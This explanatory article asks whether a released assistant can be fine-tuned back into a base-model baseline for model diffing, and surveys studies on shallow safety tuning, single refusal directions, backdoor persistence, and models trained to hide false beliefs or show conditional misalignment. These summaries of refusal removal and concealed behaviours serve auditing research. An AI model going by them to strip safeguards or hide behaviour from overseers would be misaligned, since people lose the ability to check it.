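# Can a post-trained model be fine-tuned back into a baseline for model diffing?

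## Model diffing and the missing base model

Model diffing compares two related language models to find out what training changed between them. Usually one is an ancestor of the other. For example, an investigator might compare a chat assistant with the model it was trained from to see what the later training added, strengthened or suppressed. This requires a copy of the ancestor, but some developers release only the finished assistant. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the assistant until it behaves like the model it came from, and use the result as a stand-in. How well the stand-in works, and for which questions, depends on how much of the later training the fine-tuning actually undoes.

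### From raw text to assistant

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two models released in August 2025, the larger of which has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers and a vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens. When a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In the larger gpt-oss model, each of these vectors has 2,880 numbers. The last step turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations, logits and probabilities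 change with the text.

Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for the gpt-oss models, and the larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The result of pretraining is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, another question, or the rest of an imaginary forum thread.

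Post-training is all later training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), teach it to refuse harmful requests (safety tuning), and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly (reinforcement learning). OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason at length before answering, use a browser, run Python code, and refuse a range of content. It also trained them on a chat format, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and who wrote it. A base model may never have been trained on these tokens. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. This matters for diffing because two models can only be compared on inputs that both can handle.

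Any further training of an already trained model is fine-tuning, so post-training is a large fine-tune. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to selected weight matrices, W′ = W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix W and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 92,000 numbers, compared with 8.3 million in W.

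### Why the difference is easier to read than the model

Nobody can yet tell what a model will do by reading its 100 billion weights. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, argue that the changes made by fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, since fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and has narrower targets. They add that many worrying habits, such as flattering the user or gaming a reward, emerge during fine-tuning, so these changes are also what safety researchers most want to examine. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, count something as a diff if it exists in only one of the models or if both have it but use it differently.

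Much of post-training seems to strengthen mechanisms the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines an assistant's tendency to endorse the user's stated opinion and the attention heads behind it, which are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. The mechanism already existed in the base model. Post-training left the retrieval of answers essentially unchanged, but the ten strongest heads that carry the user's opinion had more than twice the effect in the assistant (0.116 against 0.051 on average). The Qwen comparison in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* is weaker evidence for the same pattern. On introspective questions, the word "experience" was already above the 9% noise threshold in the base model, at 15%, and rose to 35% in the assistant, but "philosophy" rose to 34% from below the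 threshold. The base model got plain prompts and the assistant got chat-formatted ones, so the format may explain some of the difference.

Inheritance also has a drawback, because whatever both models share cancels out, including things an investigator might care about. For example, OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the gpt-oss pretraining data, and even a perfect comparison of the assistant with its own base model would not reveal that.

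### Four families of method

The model against which an investigator compares is the baseline, and the methods differ a good deal in what they take from it.

The most direct method is subtraction. The investigator runs the same text through both models and, at a chosen layer, subtracts the baseline's activation from the other model's for each token. Julian Minder and colleagues built a tool called the Activation Difference Lens on this idea. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the tool averages the differences over some reference text and finds the tokens that the average favours. It also adds the average back into the model during generation, which pushes the output towards the subject of the fine-tuning. Subtraction requires the baseline's weights, and both models must have the same layers and activation vectors of the same length. It also assumes that a given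 direction in activation space represents the same thing in both models, which is a reasonable assumption when one model was trained from the other but a poor one when they are unrelated. The tool also needs a strong signal, so it performs worse when developers dilute the fine-tuning data with unrelated text.

A second family first translates activations into something a person can name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list of directions, a dictionary, in the hope that each entry (a "feature") corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a request for dangerous instructions. A crosscoder, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced, learns one dictionary for two models at once. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that its training minimises, averaged over the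 data:

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the activations of models A and B on the same token, and x̂ᴬ and x̂ᴮ are the crosscoder's reconstructions. Feature i fires with strength fᵢ, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the directions that represent it in each model. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of features so that only a few fire at a time. If feature i helps to reconstruct only model B, the penalty drives dᵢᴬ towards zero. Investigators can therefore sort features by the ratio ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖). A value near one half means both models have the feature, and a value near zero or one suggests only one of them does.

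A feature that appears in only one model only suggests a real difference, because early crosscoders turned up thousands of "chat-only" features, most of which the base model also had. Barez and colleagues treat any apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further tests, partly because fine-tuning can rotate a concept's direction, and a rotated concept cannot be distinguished from a new one in the dictionary. Crosscoders can also miss features that are exclusive to one model, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once and so tends to take up the limited room in the dictionary. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) blame this bias for the failure of standard crosscoders on narrow fine-tunes, where the changes are rare and faint. Their version adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models and reserves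 80% of the dictionary for features that the two need not share.

Dumas and colleagues also tried a simpler method than the crosscoder, training a sparse autoencoder only on the difference between the two models' activations (chat minus base). To test it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they fed base activations into the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Correcting the base activations with the autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, so the autoencoder captured more of what makes the two models behave differently.

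Training any of these dictionaries requires a large number of activations from the baseline. Kassem and colleagues trained theirs on about 200 million tokens, including the baseline's own answers to 100,000 prompts. A stand-in baseline would therefore affect such a dictionary through both its activations and the text it generates.

The third family of methods compares the models' logits rather than their internals. Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text, subtract the baseline's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's, and note the tokens with the largest increases. With their recommended settings, they keep the top 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and count which appear most often. They tested this on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that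 score answers during training) prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. Tokens such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" ranked near the top, and the list as a whole pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. The method needs the baseline's logits but not its weights, and the baseline must split text into the same tokens as the other model.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, apply the same contrast while the model writes. At every step they score each candidate token by

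(1 + β) log p(fine-tuned) − β log p(baseline)

and so exaggerate whatever the fine-tuned model prefers more than its parent does. They tested this on 20 models into which fine-tuning had planted false facts. On a five-point scale for recovering the facts word for word, 16 of the 20 averaged 4 or more, and the method beat the Activation Difference Lens on 19. The formula also gives a rough idea of what a baseline is worth. With β at zero the baseline drops out, and the average score for Qwen3-32B fell to 1.82. With β at 2, and with the filter against implausible tokens switched off, it reached 4.36.

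In the fourth family, the investigator gives both models the same prompts and asks a third language model to describe how their answers differ. This is the only family that works on most commercial models, because it needs only text from the baseline. However, that text must be a reply to the same prompts. If a true base model is compared with an assistant this way, the third model will presumably report that the assistant answers questions and the base model drifts off topic, which is correct but not useful.

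### How the families compare

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared a method based on a language model with one based on sparse autoencoders. Both used only the outputs of the models being compared. In the first method, a language model listed differences between paired answers to 1,000 real user prompts, grouped similar ones, and summarised each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more". The sparse autoencoder method passed the same answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for dictionary features that fired more often on one model's answers. A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts for frequency (how often the behaviour appears at all) and accuracy (how often, when it appears, the hypothesis identifies the right model).

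The two methods performed about equally on both counts. On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice, and the describer's hypothesis was accurate every time it applied, which was on 3.4% of prompts. Only the describer reported that the answers had become shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables, though the feature method reported this as more pipe and hyphen characters.

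The third case was a Gemma model with a hidden assumption that its user is female, and neither method found it. The assumption hardly ever showed in the answers, and methods that read only outputs can't detect what doesn't appear there. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. So a plain language model now does roughly as well as a feature dictionary at describing visible behaviour, and the reason to examine internals is to find what the outputs don't show. Methods that use internals also depend most on the baseline.

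Much of this evidence comes from experiments whose baseline was not a base model. Brzozowski and colleagues, for example, compared instruction-tuned assistants with narrowly fine-tuned copies of the same models, as did Kempf and colleagues in their Qwen and Gemma experiments. The difference between a base model and a finished assistant is much larger and more mixed, so good results on these smaller differences may not carry over.

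### How the base model goes missing

Developers of open models choose how much of a model's history to publish. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone may download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. The research institute Ai2 is at the more open end of this range. It announced *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with what it calls the entire model flow and a trail back to the training data, so an investigator of Olmo 3 has little need for a substitute baseline.

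For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI published only the post-trained weights of two reasoning models, under a permissive licence, and kept the base models private. Outside researchers therefore have no base weights to subtract from the final ones. Google's DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model, poses the same difficulty. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) set out to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, but found no public base checkpoint for DiffusionGemma and had to study domain-specific fine-tunes of it instead.

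When the base model is missing, researchers can try to recreate it instead of changing the question. Fine-tuning turned the base model into the assistant, so more fine-tuning might turn the assistant back. This might take little training if post-training mostly reweighted what the base model had already learned. The result is a reverted model, and the proposal has two forms that are easy to confuse.

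The modest form removes only the refusals. OpenAI expected outsiders to do this to gpt-oss, and it fine-tuned its own unreleased versions to see how dangerous the larger model could become. A model without refusals is still an assistant that reads the chat format, reasons before it answers and follows instructions. It can therefore take the same prompts as the snapshot, and all four families of method apply to the pair unchanged. But a diff against it can show little beyond refusal and whatever else changes when refusals are removed, because the rest of post-training is in both models and cancels out.

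The ambitious form is to remove the assistant behavior altogether, as one researcher attempted with gpt-oss-20b soon after its release. The investigator returns to the pretraining task, training the snapshot on plain text with no chat markers until it continues a passage where it used to answer. The diff should then cover all of post-training. However, the target is harder to define, because OpenAI has not published the gpt-oss pretraining data and base models differ in how they behave. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean example, because the pretraining text of newer base models may contain the output of other language models. The retrained snapshot could therefore behave like a base model without behaving like the one it came from.

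Running a chat model without its chat format cannot replace fine-tuning as a way to get a baseline for diffing. The weights are the same in both modes, so on the same text the two "models" compute the same activations and logits, and the difference is zero everywhere. Brzozowski and colleagues run chat models this way, as raw predictors of text, and find that planted material surfaces more readily. The stylistic benchmark used GPT-3.5-turbo in a similar completion mode, with the warning that it was not a true base model.

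## How a wrong baseline distorts a comparison

Comparing a post-trained model with its true base model gives the whole effect of post-training, while comparing it with itself gives an empty diff. A reverted model lies somewhere between these two baselines, and the extra training may also give it properties that neither of them has.

### The error in the diff

Let B be the base model, P the post-trained model and R the reverted model. Let f be any measurement that gives a number for each of them, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, its logit for "Sorry" after a given prompt, or one coordinate of an activation. The investigator wants f(P) − f(B) but, without B, can only calculate f(P) − f(R):

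f(P) − f(R) = [f(P) − f(B)] − [f(R) − f(B)]

The first bracket is the diff we want. The second is the error, which is the remaining difference between the reverted model and the base model. Measuring P more carefully doesn't reduce it, and nobody can calculate it without B.

The error in the diff consists of leftovers and artefacts. A leftover is a change from post-training that remains in the reverted model R, so it is missing from the diff. An artefact is a change introduced by the reversion training, which the diff wrongly shows as an effect of post-training. For a single number f, the error divides exactly into these two parts. Suppose post-training raised f from 0 to 1. If f is 0.25 in R, the leftover is 0.25 and the diff shows a rise of only 0.75. If f is −0.2 in R, the reversion went too far, so there is no leftover, but an artefact of −0.2 makes the rise look like 1.2. If post-training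 never changed f, the whole error is an artefact.

The investigator made R by training P, so f(P) − f(R) is the effect of the reversion training with its sign flipped. It measures the effect of post-training only to the extent that the reversion undid post-training.

The texts used for the reversion can end up in the diff. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, for example on false facts about baking cakes. Given five test prompts and the output of the Activation Difference Lens, computed on unrelated web text, a GPT-5 agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts and no such output. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A reversion on a narrow set of texts might therefore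 produce a diff that mostly reveals those texts and obscures the broader changes from post-training. Varied text should help, since adding even a tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator scores all three models on four features. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Base (B) | Post-trained (P) | Reverted (R) | Wanted diff | Obtained diff |
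|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Chat format | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hidden bias | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Web-text style | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The reversion removed nearly all of the refusal and three quarters of the chat format, so both appear in the diff at somewhat reduced strength. It left the hidden bias unchanged in R, so P and R share it in full and it doesn't appear in the diff. The last row is an artefact of training R on web pages, which made it write more like a web page than the base model did. As a result, post-training appears to have suppressed this style. The investigator might well believe this, since it is roughly what one would expect an assistant's training to do.

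A common way to compare two such lists of numbers is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Here it is 1.43 / (1.315 × 1.193), or about 0.91, and most of that comes from refusal and chat format. Deleting the hidden bias from an otherwise perfect diff would only lower the similarity to 0.97, so a high overall score is very weak evidence that a diff captures small features correctly.

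A large error in the baseline can also be harmless if it doesn't hide the change being looked for. In a second experiment, Minder and colleagues deliberately compared chat models that had learned false facts with the base model instead of the chat model they came from. The diff then included all of the chat training, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. But that baseline had never learned the false facts, whereas a reverted model starts from the weights that contain the hidden bias.

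If the investigator removes only the refusals, without side effects, R is (0, 0.8, 0.3, 0) and the diff is (1.0, 0, 0, 0). No diffing method can find the chat format or the hidden bias in that diff. Any side effects would appear in the diff as artefacts.

### Four levels of recovery

"Behaves like a base model" can mean several things, and diffing methods differ in which of them they need.

| Level | What has to match the base model | Diffing methods that need it |
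|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Results on a chosen test | A language model's description of paired answers |
| Output distribution | Next-token probabilities | Logit subtraction, amplified decoding |
| Activations | The vectors at each layer | Activation subtraction, sparse autoencoders, crosscoders |
| Weights | The weights themselves | Interpretation of the weight change |

If two models match perfectly at the bottom level of the table, they also match at every level above it, because identical weights compute identical activations, and so on up the table. A match at a higher level doesn't guarantee a match at the levels below. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that clearly different outputs usually imply different activations at some layer, but similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations.

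**From behaviour to output distribution.** A test records only the outcome, so many different distributions can lead to the same score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models kept about the same accuracy as the originals while many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A reverted model could likewise refuse as rarely as the base model and still differ from it on most texts. That might be good enough for the description method that Kempf and colleagues tested, provided the answers match on the prompts it uses, but it isn't good enough for logit subtraction. Amplified decoding is even more sensitive, because the formula of Brzozowski and colleagues multiplies the baseline's log-probability by β, so at β = 2 any error in it is doubled.

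Even a direct comparison of distributions, which is possible when researchers test reversion on a model whose base is public, needs care. The usual measure is the average KL divergence per token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For small changes, the share of positions at which the most probable token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. However, the factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, largely because a few tokens can account for most of the average. An average KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that 1.3% of the top tokens had changed, or 5.7%. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was a much more consistent predictor: the share of top tokens that changed was a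 median of 1.05 times the total variation. The perturbations were mostly compression errors, so the exact figures may not apply to fine-tuning, but a few tokens can dominate the average there too.

The average also depends on which texts go into it. A KL of 5 between two models is large, but if it occurs only after a phrase that precedes one token in 100,000, it adds just 0.00005 to the average. Kocher and colleagues saw a similar effect in their model with 52 false beliefs. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and those words came up when the researchers switched to Spanish or multilingual reference text. A reverted model could match its base closely on English web pages and still have that false belief.

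Two models can have the same output distribution but different activations. A language model computes the logit of token y after text x as h(x) · u(y), where h(x) is the final activation and u(y) is a vector belonging to the token. Multiplying every h(x) by an invertible matrix A and every u(y) by the inverse transpose of A puts the activations in different coordinates but leaves the logits exactly the same. Subtracting one set of activations from the other would then give a large difference, even though the models behave identically.

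Close output distributions guarantee less about two models' activations than identical ones do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, two models can be at least that close and still have final activations that no linear map can turn into each other. Their construction reassigns the token vectors among the tokens and moves the activations to match. It then lengthens the token vectors until both models give almost all the probability to the same next token, which shrinks the KL divergence towards zero without changing the activations. This proves only that such pairs exist. A reverted model inherits its coordinates from P, and a short fine-tune is unlikely to rearrange them that much.

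A more realistic worry is that the reversion restores the outputs through a different internal computation. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, trained pairs of LoRA fine-tunes on identical target answers in four formats. One model in each pair received the format as an ordinary instruction, the other as a made-up code. Both learned the formats almost perfectly. Zhou then ran each model's late layers on activations from either its own early layers or the base model's. The code-trained model's late layers depended more on its own early layers, by 5.6 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two models learned to respond to different requests, so this is weaker than showing that one function has two implementations. But it does show that we can infer little from matching answers about where training changed the model.

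Zhou also applied this test to five released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, at the first token where each pair disagreed. Swapping in the instruction-tuned late layers favoured the instruction-tuned model's token by 2.4 logits when the early layers were also instruction-tuned, but by only 0.8 when they came from the base model. Reverting only the early layers could therefore remove about two thirds of this effect while leaving the late layers unchanged. The outputs would look largely like the base model's, but an activation diff in the late layers would still contain many differences left over from post-training.

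Activations on a finite set of texts don't determine the weights. If a weight matrix W changes by E, its output for an input x stays the same whenever Ex = 0, so the change can go undetected until some text produces an input for which Ex is not zero. The weights also depend on the training method. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that, at equal accuracy on the same task, LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices that were nearly perpendicular to all the existing ones, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

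A wrong baseline is a serious problem for methods that work on the weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) trains an adapter on weight changes with known descriptions, and a fine-tuned model with this adapter describes how it has changed. If the reversion used LoRA, the weight difference between P and R is exactly the LoRA correction with its sign flipped. At rank 16, a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix can differ in at most 16 independent directions, whatever post-training did to it. At best, the method would describe the reversion training rather than the original post-training.

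### Behaviours that the reversion data never show

If a behaviour does not affect how well a model predicts the training texts, training does not directly penalise it. Training on web pages might still remove it for other reasons.

The behaviour may affect how the model processes ordinary text. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations on unrelated text, and in two of three models, cancelling this shift improved predictions on pretraining text. Training on pretraining text would therefore tend to remove the shift. But a behaviour learned as a small part of broad, varied post-training may not shift activations on unrelated text enough for this to work.

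The behaviour may also share mechanisms with something the training does change. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* using backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger phrase. They planted eight in each of several models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, but removing the one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. They also measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block. A backdoor usually survived the removal of another unless the activations moved by nearly the same amounts as when it was removed directly. Every trigger was three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

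The control run is more informative about a reverted model because it is the closest of these runs to retraining an assistant on plain text, although it was short. It used about 84 million tokens of the same kind of web text without any triggers, and all the backdoors survived.

Other fine-tuning has been more destructive to backdoors, so their survival is not certain. In 115 experiments on AI agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that planting a second, harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that backdoors with ordinary triggers mostly faded after training on unrelated tasks. Partial removal is also enough for a diff, since a behaviour that the reversion weakens by half will still appear at half strength.

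If the behaviour is hidden, the investigator can't tell which of these has happened, because they don't know which prompts to try. Refusals are easy to check. When a hidden behaviour survives the reversion in full, the diff looks the same as if post-training had never introduced it. Experiments that plant a known change and then reverse it can measure how often this occurs, but only for the kinds of behaviour that researchers think to plant.

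Standard tests can miss behaviour that remains after further fine-tuning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes a model misbehave well beyond coding, and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. Harmful answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the original training data, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%, because the chat examples had removed most of the misbehaviour. Even an investigator who happened to choose that prompt and sampled 100 answers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no harmful ones.

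The results differed when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start, which is closer to how real post-training works. With 20% insecure code, harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions but reached 22.3% with the Python prompt. Such a model appears harmless on the usual questions before any reversion begins, and web pages seldom resemble the prompt that triggers the behaviour.

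## How shallow safety tuning is in outputs and activations

When a developer releases both the base model and the assistant, researchers can measure directly what post-training changed. They have studied refusal the most, and the claim that post-training is shallow comes mainly from that work. One version of the claim is that safety tuning changes only the first few tokens of a model's output. The other is that a single direction in the model's activations controls whether it refuses. Both versions date from 2024, and later work supports them only in part.

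### The first few tokens of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model, then ran both versions over the same text. At each position in the answer, they computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions, which was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

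The base models could also continue a refusal that had been started for them. When Qi and colleagues made them begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The chat version of Llama-2 opened 96% of its answers to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". So safety tuning mostly had to make the opening words of a refusal likely, because the models had already learned the rest in pretraining. Reversing safety tuning with a short fine-tune of the Llama-2 chat model on harmful examples also changed its predictions most at the first few tokens.

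Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this shortcut in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A token that the model already predicts with confidence produces only a small gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights. They prove that if the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predicted probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.14C, so training on later tokens changes the weights little. However, the probabilities they measured in two Llama base models levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the limit is C, which is too loose to show that the gradient is small. The explanation is still plausible because the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the theorem only gives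 a useful limit when the probabilities are much higher than those measured.

Some newer training methods affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly overall. Between token positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow tuning has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes models trained to reason about safety. Their KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout their answers to safety prompts and is very low on general prompts.

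However, a model can differ greatly from its base model without deep safety tuning. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the request and then decides whether to answer. Its predictions differed from the base model's from the first token to the last, but so did those of an unaligned model with the same format. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models continued through the assessment, peaked near the decision and then shrank. Applying the Llama-2 result to models such as gpt-oss, which also reason before they answer, would therefore be risky.

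### One refusal direction, or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model's activation space that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as when a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

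Removing the direction hardly changed the models' other abilities. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The result is close to the modest form of reversion, which removes only the refusals.

Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger. The effect depended on the prompt. With Meta's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, Llama-2 models with the direction removed gave harmful answers to at most 23% of test requests, compared with 78 to 84% for the altered Qwen models. Some of Llama-2's safety tuning evidently worked through something other than that direction.

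Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction covers every kind of refusal. They computed separate directions for 11 categories, some about safety and others about requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, sharply reduced safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% in the other categories, such as incomplete requests. A reverted model could therefore pass a test on harmful requests and still decline other requests the way an assistant does, because of leftover post-training.

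Models also seem to recognise harmful requests separately from refusing them. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the chat-format tokens that follow. A model can stop refusing and still represent the request as harmful.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same separation in models that lost some of their refusals by accident. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. A linear classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations. This signal is left over from post-training only if the base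 model lacked it, which an investigator cannot check without the base model. The base model may well have had it, since its pretraining text describes plenty of crime and violence.

The same experiments suggest that reversion may be hard to reproduce. Runs that differed only in their random seed had harmful compliance rates a median of 5 points apart, and at most 26 points apart. Two investigators using the same recipe could therefore get noticeably different baselines.

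Activations also give reason to doubt that safety tuning is only a few tokens deep. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that open an assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined the activations there. The later these tokens appeared in the answer, the more clearly their activations separated harmful from harmless content. The answer's ordinary tokens carried much less of this signal. So a chat model can predict the next harmful token almost exactly as its base model does and still carry a strong signal of harmfulness in its activations. Comparing the two models only on plain text would miss that signal.

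### Base models refuse too

Base models refuse some harmful requests, so a model with no refusals is a poor stand-in for one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that opened with a refusal phrase. The base model refused 21% of the requests, a version with only instruction tuning refused 99%, and Meta's finished assistant refused 98%. An earlier experiment, which the paper builds on, also used 100 harmful requests and tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% and their chat versions 90%.

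One objection is that some of these "base" models had already seen assistant data. Alibaba mixed instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models into Qwen2's pretraining data, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Web pages collected since late 2022 also contain many of ChatGPT's refusals.

Meta collected LLaMA 1's web pages before ChatGPT came out, yet the model still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and often said that it didn't understand or didn't know how, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, refused 13%. Contamination with ChatGPT output probably explains why some base models refuse in the style of a chat assistant, but it doesn't explain why they refuse at all. Sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that"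 are common enough on the web that a base model could learn to refuse from them.

These rates also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt described a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request. A base model therefore has no single refusal rate to use as a target for reversion.

Results from Qi and colleagues suggest that a reversion could easily overshoot, though they don't make this comparison themselves. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their instructions. Only six steps of fine-tuning raised the chat version's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. An investigator who used the fine-tuned model as a baseline would conclude that post-training had cut harmful answers by 86 percentage points, when the true figure is about 67. The 19-point overshoot is approximate because the base and fine-tuned rates come from separate experiments.

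Even a matching refusal rate may be weak evidence that a reversion worked. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, even though it is a finished assistant. A refusal test could hardly distinguish it from a base model, so a reverted version could pass the test whether or not the reversion had worked.

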